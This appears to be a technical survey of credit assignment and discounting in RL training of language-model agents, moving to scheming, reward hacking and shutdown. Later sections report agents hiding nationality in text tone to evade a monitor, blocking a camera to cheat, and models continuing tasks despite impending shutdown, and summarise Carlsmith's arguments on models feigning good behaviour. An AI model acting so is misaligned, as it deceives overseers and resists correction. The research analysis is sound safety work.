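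## How credit reaches early actions, and methods that restore discounted returns

With a single reward at the end and no discount, an early investigation has its full value in the objective. But the optimiser has only a batch of successes and failures, and it has to spread credit for them over hundreds of actions, a problem called *credit assignment*. The updates can discourage exploration even when the objective favours it, as when RL² learned to avoid exploration that would have raised its total reward.

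### One early action under GRPO

Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test. On its first turn, it either reads the error log or starts editing, with equal probability. It succeeds in 60% of rollouts that start with reading the log and 40% of those that start with editing. In a large group the mean reward is 0.5, so under the mean-only rule a success gets an advantage of +0.5 and a failure gets −0.5. The tokens for the first action receive their rollout's advantage, so the tokens for reading the log receive 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 on average, and those for starting to edit receive −0.1. These averages equal each choice's success rate minus the overall success rate.

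This works for any action in a rollout. If R is the final reward and b a baseline that the action cannot influence, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - b \mid S_t, A_t\right] = Q(S_t, A_t) - b$$

where Q is the probability of success after taking action A in state S. An action that makes no difference, such as listing a directory on turn 12, has the same Q as its alternatives, and equal pushes on all alternatives cancel. Giving every token the same advantage is therefore unbiased, at least before clipping and the other adjustments in a full GRPO recipe.

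It is also noisy. In 40% of the rollouts that begin by reading the log, the update makes that action less likely. The 20-point difference in success rate between the two openings reaches twice its standard error after about 100 rollouts, or twelve groups of eight. A 2-point difference would take about 10,000 rollouts.

Long rollouts make this worse. The variance of a 0/1 reward never exceeds 0.25, but the update multiplies that reward by the gradient of every action in the rollout, including those that had no effect. If all actions contribute about equally to the noise, the variance of the update grows in proportion to their number. Learning one decisive choice from 50-turn rollouts then takes about ten times as many samples as learning it from 5-turn rollouts.

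### The same action with a learned value function

PPO can give the log-reading turn its own score by using GAE, which combines the step-by-step changes in the value network's prediction V:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

If the network is accurate and γ is 1, its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 once the log is in the context. At λ = 0, reading the log gets an advantage of +0.1 in every rollout, whether or not the rollout succeeds, and the noise from later events disappears.

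Now suppose the network has not learned that logs are useful. Its prediction stays at 0.5 and jumps to 0.9 only ten turns later, when the agent finds the faulty line. At λ = 0, the log gets no credit. At λ = 0.95 per turn, it gets 60% of the later jump, or 36% if γ is also 0.95. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the sum reduces to R − V(S_t), the same kind of signal that GRPO uses, but with a baseline that depends on the current state. The errors that a low λ lets in especially affect information-gathering, because its benefit appears late and the network has to predict it early.

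The effect of λ, like that of γ, depends on whether it is applied per token or per turn. With λ = 0.95 per token, an event 500 tokens later has a weight of less than one in a hundred billion.

### What shared openings add

GRPO is less blind to individual steps than its formula suggests. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, point out that siblings often begin with the same tokens. Those tokens have identical gradients, so their advantages add up. If m siblings share an opening, the total push on it is

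$$m \times \frac{\text{mean reward of those } m - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If five of eight siblings start by reading the log and three of the five succeed, while one of the other three succeeds, the group mean is 0.5. Before the division, the net push is 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.5 on reading and 3 × (0.33 − 0.5) = −0.5 on editing. Outcome rewards have produced a score for a single step, without a separate model to judge steps. (Such a model is called a process reward model, hence the title.)

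Sullivan and Koller trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six answers, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. A group counts if just two of its answers start with the same word, so it is more informative that the shared portion of the text grew sharply during training. Their equation rearranges the GRPO update without adding information to it. For an agent, the benefit probably fades quickly, because rollouts in the same group word their reasoning differently and diverge within the first turn or so. By the time the agent reads a log on turn 5, two rollouts will rarely have the same preceding tokens.

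The same sum can make the first move of the best rollout less likely. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, walked down a binary tree by choosing left or right four times. One path earned +1, the other seven paths with the same first move earned −1, and the remaining eight paths earned +0.7. The +1 path has the highest reward, but if the later moves are random, its first move leads to an average reward of −0.75, so GRPO makes that move less likely. Over five runs, the models found the best path early in training but then stopped taking it, and never took it in the last 50 steps.

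This is more accurately called a property of policy gradients, which score an opening by what the current policy does next, though Sullivan and Koller call it a flaw in GRPO. The chicken-and-egg problem of exploration has the same source. Sullivan and Koller's remedy, λ-GRPO (a different λ from the one in GAE), divides each token's update by the number of siblings that share it. It took the best path 75% of the time in the same test. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons with GRPO and lowered it slightly in the fourth. The division removes the weighting by frequency that makes GRPO follow the average reward, so the improvement comes with some bias.

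### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Sibling rollouts can also reach the same state after their texts have diverged. A shopping agent sees the same page of search results repeatedly, and an agent in a simulated house revisits the same room. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated states to score individual turns. Its method, GiGPO, first computes the usual group-relative advantage for each rollout. It then groups all actions that siblings took from the same state and gives each action its discounted return from that turn on. An action's advantage within its group is its return minus the group's mean return, divided in some versions by the standard deviation of the group's returns. The final advantage is the sum of the rollout's advantage and the action's advantage.

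In their illustration, one agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another agent in the same group goes to the next page of results and never finds the item. If γ is 0.95 per turn and the purchase earns a reward of 1, the returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for moving to the next page. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. Without discounting (γ = 1), opening the right item and opening the wrong one would have the same advantage, because both came before the same purchase.

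This ranking makes sense if the results page already showed which item was right. But if the agent could find out only by opening an item, GiGPO scores that test lower than the choice it made possible, because it matches states of the environment and ignores what the agent has learned. For an in-context learner, the same results page is a different situation before and after a test, so comparing the two understates the value of information.

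The method did well on two benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text, with up to 50 steps) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a value network | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
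| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, subtracting the mean only | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

The value network helped the larger model slightly and hurt the smaller one, which is consistent with the idea that the network helps more when it predicts well. When Feng and colleagues removed either the rollout score or the action score from GiGPO, performance fell substantially. They did not test the action score at γ = 1, so the gain could come from comparing actions within a state, from the discount, or from both.

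GiGPO's extra calculation takes about half a second in a six-minute training step. More than 65% of the state groups in ALFWorld contained at least two actions. Exact repeats of a state should be much rarer in a large code base, and when no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

*PlanPO* (2026) describes one normalised reward per rollout, rather than step-level credit, as the common approach in recent agent training. Benchmarks also limit what this research can show about learning in context. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) trains on the same two benchmarks with eight siblings per task, and its agent's observation history holds only two pairs. Information from turn 5 will usually have left the prompt long before turn 20, so no method of assigning credit can make it useful then.

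### Lower regret and abandoned arms

Bandits allow a cleaner test of what an agent learns about exploration, because the experimenter knows the best arm. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits that lasted 50 pulls each. Before each pull, the model read each arm's pull count and average reward, reasoned in text, and named an arm.

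They used PPO with a reward after every pull and set γ and λ separately within and between turns. Within a turn, both were 1, so a token early in the reasoning got full credit for the pull it led to. Between turns, both were 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 pulls. They also estimated the value of continuing after pull 50, as if the trial had no fixed end.

One version of the training used the bandit's own reward. A second used a less noisy reward based on how far the chosen arm's true average fell short of the best arm's. A third gave a reward of 1 whenever the model chose the same arm as UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. This third version set γ and λ between turns to 0 because its reward depends only on the current choice. Another model was trained by supervised imitation of UCB.

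Regret fell, but the trained 7B models were more likely to stop choosing the best arm. Chen and colleagues count a *suffix failure* at pull 50 if the agent never chooses the best arm from then until pull 300. The table covers the 7B models they trained and tested on bandits with normally distributed rewards.

| Agent | Best arm chosen, first 50 pulls | Average reward over 300 pulls | Suffix failures at pull 50 |
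|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.4% | 0.79 | 0% |
| RL, bandit reward | 61.1% | 1.01 | 1.6% |
| RL, regret-based reward | 63.7% | 1.01 | 3.1% |
| RL, agreement with UCB | 70.7% | 1.05 | 7.8% |
| Supervised imitation of UCB | 69.4% | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| UCB itself | 67.7% | 1.04 | 3.1% |
| Always the best average so far | 65.4% | 1.01 | 25.0% |

They attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. Most pulls in a trial exploit an arm that already looks good, so the few pulls where exploration matters contribute little to the update. It is also hard to credit an early exploratory pull for later rewards, which adds to the problem.

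The model trained to agree with UCB shows one way this can happen. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm grows slowly with the total number of pulls, so the algorithm eventually tries every arm again. The trained model used a similar formula, but its bonus depended only on how often it had pulled that arm. Once the model stopped pulling an arm that looked bad, the bonus stayed fixed and the model could ignore the arm forever. Late in a trial, UCB nearly always picks the arm with the best average, so the model could collect most of the reward for agreement by being greedy.

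The failure rates come from 64 test bandits, so 1.6% is one bandit and 7.8% is five. The model trained on the bandit's own reward failed less often than UCB at pull 50 and equally often at pull 150. The untrained model's perfect record doesn't show skill, because it chose the arm with the best average only 49% of the time in the first 50 pulls and kept coming back to every arm, including the bad ones. In the 3B models, training instead reduced suffix failures, from 12.5% of bandits to 6.2% with the bandit reward and to none with the regret-based reward.

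These results cannot show whether discounting caused the greedy behaviour, because Chen and colleagues did not vary γ while holding the reward fixed. By the two-arm formula, γ = 0.95 justifies only as much exploration on the first pull as an undiscounted trial of 20 pulls, but the test lasted 300 pulls, so this objective favours some early commitment. The model with the most suffix failures had a discount factor of 0 between turns, but it was also imitating a teacher, and supervised imitation with no discount factor produced nearly as many failures.

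### LaMer: one discount within attempts, another between them

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with the trial structure of RL², in which an agent attempts the same task over several episodes. In its framework, LaMer, the agent gets up to three episodes, each starting from the same initial state. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next episode begins with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The trial ends at the first success.

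Let g be the discounted return within an episode, with discount factor γ_step. An action at step t of episode n, numbering episodes from 0, gets the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The second discount factor, γ_traj, controls how much credit an action gets for success in later episodes, and its default value is 0.6. If the agent loses a game of MineSweeper but reveals several safe squares, then uses them to win the second game, the moves in the first game get 0.6 times the second game's return. Ordinary single-episode training would give those moves no credit.

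Because the trial stops at the first success, the objective has a simple form. Leaving aside γ_step and counting a success as 1, it is

$$J = P(\text{solved on attempt 1}) + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\,P(\text{first solved on 2}) + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,P(\text{first solved on 3})$$

At γ_traj = 0, only the first attempt counts. At γ_traj = 1, the objective is the probability of solving the task within three attempts, with no reward for solving it sooner. A coding agent has the same objective if it may run its tests three times within one rollout and receives a reward of 1 if they finally pass. At γ_traj = 0.6, giving up 10 percentage points of first-attempt success raises the objective if the agent then solves more than 16.7 percentage points of additional tasks on the second attempt.

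The update gives second-episode actions full weight instead of a weight of 0.6, so it does not exactly follow the gradient of J. The same is true of the common update that Nota and Thomas analysed.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with GiGPO as the underlying algorithm. For each task, they used eight trials of up to three episodes for LaMer and 24 separate episodes for the baselines, so LaMer had no more episodes than the baselines. The table gives the share of tasks solved within one and three attempts.

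| Environment | Attempts allowed | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 1 | 22.9% | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Sokoban | 3 | 27.0% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 1 | 36.3% | 52.0% | 44.1% |
| MineSweeper | 3 | 40.4% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 1 | 72.9% | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| WebShop | 3 | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected from its objective. With the weights 1, 0.6 and 0.36, LaMer's MineSweeper results are worth 0.60 and GiGPO's 0.54, so the weaker first attempt was worthwhile by LaMer's own measure. The baselines gained little from extra attempts. Ordinary RL had made their behaviour less varied, while the LaMer agents kept more of the original model's variety. In a separate test on types of household task not seen in training, LaMer solved 81.0% of tasks that involve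 cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL.

First-attempt losses are not inevitable. With Llama 3.1 8B on MineSweeper, LaMer beat GiGPO on the first attempt as well, by 47.7% to 39.1%.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two-discount return, because other things changed too. The baselines in the table had no memory of earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the GiGPO agent past attempts and reflections at test time, it solved 60.4% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, so memory alone accounts for about 5 of the 19 points. Memory accounts for about 4 of the 12 points on Sokoban, but it slightly lowered the score on WebShop. However, the GiGPO agent had not been trained to use this memory, and would probably have done better if it had.

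LaMer's performance also depends on reflection. With past attempts but no reflections in memory, it solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles, fewer than GiGPO solved without any memory. With only reflections in memory, it solved 56.4% of Sokoban puzzles and 80.5% of MineSweeper games, more than with both reflections and past attempts. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary RL because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

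### Final success or a count of successes

*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's performance after it has adapted is what matters. It trains agents on trials of three episodes, with reflections, and rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. For episode scores R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards are R₁, R₂ − R₁ and R₃ − R₂, which sum to R₃. The stated objective therefore depends only on the final episode, like the extreme form of E-RL².

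The update departs from that objective because it also uses γ_traj = 0.6. If the discounted rewards are added up as in LaMer, an action in the first episode gets

$$R_1 + 0.6\,(R_2 - R_1) + 0.36\,(R_3 - R_2) = 0.40\,R_1 + 0.24\,R_2 + 0.36\,R_3$$

The first episode then has the largest weight. The formula in *MAGE* differs slightly from LaMer's because each later return it adds already includes the returns after it. Taken literally, it gives weights of 0.40, −0.12 and 0.72. On either reading, the discount restores a reward for early success that the differences were meant to cancel. Under LaMer's sum, only γ_traj = 1 cancels it completely.

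*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses no discount. Its method, ORBIT, plays three episodes per trial and gives one reward at the end, equal to the total number of successes. It then applies mean-only GRPO to that reward. If four sibling trials have 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes, every token in the trial with 2 gets an advantage of +0.5, including tokens from the episode that failed.

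Leaving aside discounts within an episode, the methods weight later results as follows.

| Method | Weight of episodes 1, 2 and 3 for an action in episode 1 | Does each action get its own return? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on single episodes | 1, 0, 0 | Depends on the algorithm |
| LaMer | 1, 0.6, 0.36, stopping at the first success | Yes |
| MAGE, with LaMer's sum | 0.40, 0.24, 0.36 | Yes |
| ORBIT | 1, 1, 1 | No |

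ORBIT's rule also credits actions in the third episode for successes in the first, which they could not have caused. By the earlier argument, this adds noise but no bias. Lin and colleagues accept the noise deliberately, citing a report on the Kimi K1.5 model. Its developers found that not using a value function to assign credit to each step encouraged the model to try varied approaches and recover from mistakes. Scoring each step can penalize a wrong turn that teaches the agent something, even when the trial succeeds.

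ORBIT trained Qwen3 8B on five games, including MineSweeper and Wordle, and tested it on two games it had not practised. In the third episode, the ORBIT model solved 55% of mazes, compared with 45% for a model trained on single episodes of the same games and 22% for the original model. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the ORBIT model scored 59%, the single-episode model 21% and the original model 27%. ORBIT used neither reflection prompts nor external memory, the parts of LaMer that complicate the earlier comparison, so its gains do not depend on them.

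The evidence that ORBIT explores more is weaker. After failing a first maze, its agent visited an average of 4.69 new squares in the second episode, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single episodes and 1.64 for the original model. Single-episode training therefore accounts for most of the increase over the original model. ORBIT's advantage in success is larger, which suggests it mainly learned to make better use of what it had seen.

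MAGE's best result was on WebShop, where it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode, while GiGPO reached 79.7% and LaMer 70.3%. These figures are the share of tasks solved at least once so far, not the success rate in the latest episode, so the test does not closely match MAGE's objective. Jiang and colleagues also reported a much higher figure for LaMer, 89.1% within three attempts. The set-ups differ, for example in whether the model reasons at length before acting, but such a large gap suggests these methods are sensitive to details other than the return.

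### Discounting apart from repeated attempts

LaMer, MAGE and ORBIT all let an agent try again with its earlier attempts in context, and all credit early actions for later success. ORBIT shows that this can work with γ = 1 and one shared advantage, so training a language model to improve over a few attempts does not require a discount.

Credit between attempts seems to matter. Yang and colleagues tested a version of MAGE that kept the series of episodes but scored each episode only on its own result, which amounts to γ_traj = 0. It still improved from one episode to the next, but ended with lower success rates than the full method. Rentschler and Roberts found something similar in Frozen Lake, where removing all weight on later episodes reduced the score but left the agent some ability to adapt. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that used LaMer's cumulative return. It nearly matched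 full MAGE on ALFWorld (89.8% versus 91.4%), but on WebShop it improved by less than one percentage point over the episodes. This version and full MAGE both used γ_traj = 0.6, so they differed in which successes they rewarded, not in how much they discounted them.

LaMer provides the most direct evidence on the size of the discount, because Jiang and colleagues varied γ_traj and kept the rest of the method the same. For success within three attempts, 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper. They interpret this as a balance between exploration and exploitation that differs by environment. MineSweeper hides the mines, so a failed game can reveal a lot, while a Sokoban player sees the whole board from the start. WebShop fits this explanation less well, because it also hides information but did best with 0.6.

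The balance does not explain why γ_traj = 0.6 gave higher success within three attempts than γ_traj = 1. This measure counts a success on any attempt equally, as LaMer's objective does at γ_traj = 1 if discounting within episodes is ignored, so a perfect optimiser would score highest on it with no discount between attempts. The discount therefore seems to have helped the optimiser, probably by making the credit for early actions less noisy, as Zhang and colleagues found for simulated robots. If so, the value 0.6 does not measure how much later success is worth.

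The value γ_traj = 0.6 is also suited to very short trials. It gives the third attempt 36% of the weight of the first, but it would give a tenth attempt only 1%. If an agent retried dozens of times, an early test that helped only in late attempts would get almost no credit, so a developer who used the same value for longer trials could lose the exploration it was meant to encourage.

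## How far ahead the trained model is led to care

The methods in the previous section changed how much credit an early action gets for a later success, but only for successes that came before the trial was scored. A trained agent may also act on consequences that come after scoring, such as whether its code will still work next year.

The *scored horizon* is the span of consequences that can change the reward used in an update. *Planning* is how far ahead the model thinks within a rollout. The *horizon of concern* is how far ahead the trained model's choices take consequences into account, whether or not training scored those consequences. A chess program may search twenty moves ahead although nothing after the game affects its choices, while a coding model may plan one step at a time and still refuse to delete a backup because somebody could need it next year. Developers choose the scored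 horizon, but they have to infer the horizon of concern from the trained model's behavior.

### What the final score can reach

With γ = 1, a terminal reward gives equal weight to consequences at any time up to scoring and none to later ones. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 300 turns before a test suite scores the result. On turn 2 it restores a missing file, without which the tests would fail. Success counts as much for that action as for the last edit on turn 299. If a library change breaks the fix a month later, the reward stays the same because the update has already used it.

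With γ below 1, the weight falls gradually with delay instead of staying constant. For any γ, effects that come after scoring get zero weight.

*IterResearch* (2025) trains a research agent with a milder discount of 0.995 per step. At that rate, the third step of a search that succeeds in five steps gets 7.8% more reward than the third step of one that takes twenty. In the paper's comparison, discounting reduced average search length by 5.7%. *ProCredit* (2026), which calls this effect a length tax, reports that discounting shortened agents' rollouts in all three of its task difficulty groups. Both results are about what agents do before they are scored.

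### The incentivised episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Part of the answer depends on what counts as an episode. Training directly punishes a model for ignoring an action's consequences only within a certain time after the action, which Carlsmith calls the *incentivised episode*. If a training run lasts from January to July, the incentivised episode can be at most six months long, because no update can depend on anything that happens after the run ends. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural unit the developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

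The intuitive episode can differ from the incentivised episode. In RL², one run through the maze is an intuitive episode, but the incentivised episode is the whole trial. A similar mistake is possible with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Training also adjusts the model's processing of each token to help it predict later ones, so predicting one token is not a complete task, though it looks like one.

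In GRPO, if every rollout starts from a fresh copy of its environment, the incentivised episode ends when the developer's software scores the rollout, which can be long after the agent's last action. A developer who waits a week to count users' complaints before scoring a rollout extends the episode by a week. Carlsmith warns that developers can also extend it by accident, by revising the rewards of old rollouts. If they lower a reward whenever they discover a cheat, training favours cheats that stay hidden for longer.

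### Goals without a time limit

Training might lead a model to care about what happens after scoring, even though it never rewards that concern. If every rollout lasted 100 turns, a model could earn full reward while ignoring everything more than 100 turns away. But language-model rollouts range from a few turns to thousands, and at γ = 1 a late success counts in full. A model that looked ahead only a fixed number of turns would lose reward on some of the rollouts longer than that, while a model with a longer limit, or none, would not. A model that aims to make the tests pass before scoring and one that aims to make the software work can therefore earn the same reward throughout training, although only the second has a reason to care about what happens next year.

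Carlsmith argues more generally that goals have no time limit by default. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes might acquire the goal of solving the problem, and that goal could persist after the five minutes are up. Models may also measure time in units such as clicks rather than in calendar time. If a model learns to finish within 100 clicks, and a user takes a week to reply between two of them, that limit spans more than a week.

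Discounting might supply the missing limit on how far ahead the model cares. A model trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per turn could apply the same declining weights to consequences after scoring. But with a single reward at the end, discounting only gives more value to successes that take fewer turns, so the model could equally well learn to finish quickly without acquiring a general preference for earlier consequences.

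The main objection to the argument is that nothing in the reward selects for concern about what happens after scoring, and training sometimes selects against it. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century. The model fails the task, and the update makes such letters less likely. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose. For example, they can offer a model trained to collect gold coins the chance to give up some now for more after scoring, and train it to refuse.

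The strength of this objection depends on how often the conflict arises. Suppose one task in a thousand offers an action that does some good after scoring but lowers the chance of passing the tests by 10 percentage points. By the calculation used earlier for the log-reading agent, a 10-point difference can be distinguished from noise after about 400 relevant rollouts, or 400,000 rollouts in total. On the other 999 tasks, a model earns the same reward whether or not it cares about next year. What the model learns about the rare cases then depends mostly on how it generalises from the common ones.

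The case for longer concern also assumes that training gives the model goals, which then generalise to new situations. If the model has only learned habits, such as reading the log and running the tests, it has no goal that could extend past scoring. Carlsmith thinks that even quite advanced models may be partly like this, as people are. Human evolution offers a precedent for longer concern, since some people care about the distant future even though its events never affected which of their ancestors survived. But Carlsmith doubts that this is a good forecast for AI, because many capable people show no such concern.

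Deliberate conflicts become less reliable once a model understands that it is in training. A model that wants coins over all time could turn down later coins, because accepting them would lead the developers to change its goals. Carlsmith also considers whether training could lengthen a model's goals because a model with long-term goals might pursue reward to protect them. But gradient descent works by small changes, and making a goal slightly longer-term may not raise the reward at all. Carlsmith doubts that training would lengthen goals this way but does not rule it out.

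The objection also overlooks that a reward can depend on a forecast of later events. Developers train models to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that would not go off for ten years. The model is rewarded immediately, based on a grader's forecast. Carlsmith does not count forecast effects as part of the incentivised episode, but accepts that rewarding them can push a model towards long-term goals. Rewards from a test suite involve no such forecast unless developers include one, for instance by checking that code will be easy to maintain.

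Longer rollouts probably make a model somewhat more likely to care about what happens after scoring. Carlsmith's most concrete reason is that they give the model practice in reasoning about distant consequences, a skill it could then use to pursue a longer-term goal. But a month-long rollout gives the model no direct reason to care about the next century.

### When effects last beyond a rollout

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners with γ = 0 really ignore the future. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it cannot observe:

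| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per step, and one that always defects receives −0.5. With γ = 0, a simple policy gradient learned to defect, which is optimal for that objective.

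Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training on top. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The learners still had γ = 0, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate. Their own updates ignored the next step, but a learner that had been cooperating started from a better position, so the selection process was more likely to copy it. (Krueger and colleagues call this selection process the outer loop, though here it is a second layer above the training that changes the weights.)

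Cooperation sometimes appeared even without that layer. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ = 0. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its reward estimate for the current action includes benefits that the earlier one produced.

In a simulated news feed, where the recommended articles change what users like and which users stay, the same selection process made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to counter the effects of selection by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of each action went to a different learner. This brought cooperation in the game close to its original level in most settings, but did not work well in the news feed.

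Krueger and colleagues did not study language models, so applying their result to them requires some inference. For the result to apply, a rollout would have to change something that persists into later rollouts, such as a shared disk, a memory file, a code repository that nobody resets or a returning user. The training process would also have to favour the model that made the change when the benefit arrives. Selection between whole training runs could do this if developers train several versions of a model in persistent environments and keep the one with the best recent results.

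Ordinary GRPO meets neither condition when each rollout gets a fresh sandbox. Its group comparison also offers some protection, because subtracting the group mean removes any benefit that all siblings inherit from a shared state. In the game above, defecting would therefore still score 0.5 higher. Carlsmith also notes that choosing between finished runs has a weak effect compared with gradient updates. Picking the best of eight runs provides at most three bits of information. The risk would be greater if developers continually updated a model on conversations with returning users and kept choosing between versions by how users responded. Trials such as LaMer's deliberately connect several attempts, but the scored horizon already includes them all.

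### MONA: a short horizon with approval for foresight

The scored horizon can also be made shorter on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary RL trains each action on its own reward and all later rewards, but MONA chooses

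$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0 between steps. For a language model, a step can be a whole message, so all the tokens in it still get credit for the message's result.

The overseer's approval must be a forecast made without using the action's actual results. The agent can then earn reward for a good early step only if the overseer can see in advance why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of the incentives, a MONA agent gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards, while an ordinary RL agent can gain from influencing all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step.

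The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary RL in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

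In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Changing only the nationality made that agent's decisions much less accurate but did not affect the accuracy of the MONA agent's decisions. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

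The third environment varied the optimisation horizon directly. An agent in a small grid with two boxes earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could score with both. With good approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents with a one-step horizon couldn't perform well, but those with an intermediate horizon still solved the task without cheating.

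These results are good evidence that the optimisation horizon affects multi-step cheating, because the rewards stayed the same. But the environments were built to make such cheating possible, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected its learning.

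The results depend on keeping actual outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of a summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The agent again learned to cheat, by signaling nationality to the frozen copy.

MONA limits what training rewards, but the trained model may still look further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training on the next token alone produces models that write coherent paragraphs. Approval might even lead the model to care about outcomes further in the future, since the overseer rewards actions that seem good for the long term. Carlsmith discusses this kind of training, using the example of a company that rewards a model for decisions that look likely to raise next year's profit. The model could learn to please the grader, come to value long-term profit, or acquire a different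 long-term goal that the grader cannot distinguish from the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues measured cheating within the episode, which does not show which of these a MONA agent has learned.

### DReST: neutrality about when a run ends

If developers score interrupted rollouts as failures, an agent with a terminal reward has a reason to avoid shutdown during a rollout, even if it cares about nothing after scoring. With γ = 1, an agent shut down one turn before scoring loses the whole reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept answering problems in 88% to 95% of runs. As Thorstad notes, they had instructions to complete the task, which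 is enough to explain much of this behavior.

Discounting does not remove the incentive to delay shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before a scheduled shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and collect a coin worth 4 one step later than the smaller coin. The larger coin's discounted value is 4γ, so the agent presses the button if γ is above 0.5 and prefers the shorter run if γ is below 0.5. It is indifferent only at 0.5, and this threshold depends on the coins' values.

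Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a reward that makes an agent neutral between runs of different lengths, while it still tries to do well within a run of any given length. They call it DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times without remembering earlier runs. On run i, a coin worth c earns

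$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1 and discounts repetition, whereas γ discounts delay. Suppose λ is 0.9, two lengths are available, and the agent chose the long run in three of its first four attempts. On the fifth, the multiplier is 0.9 for a long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

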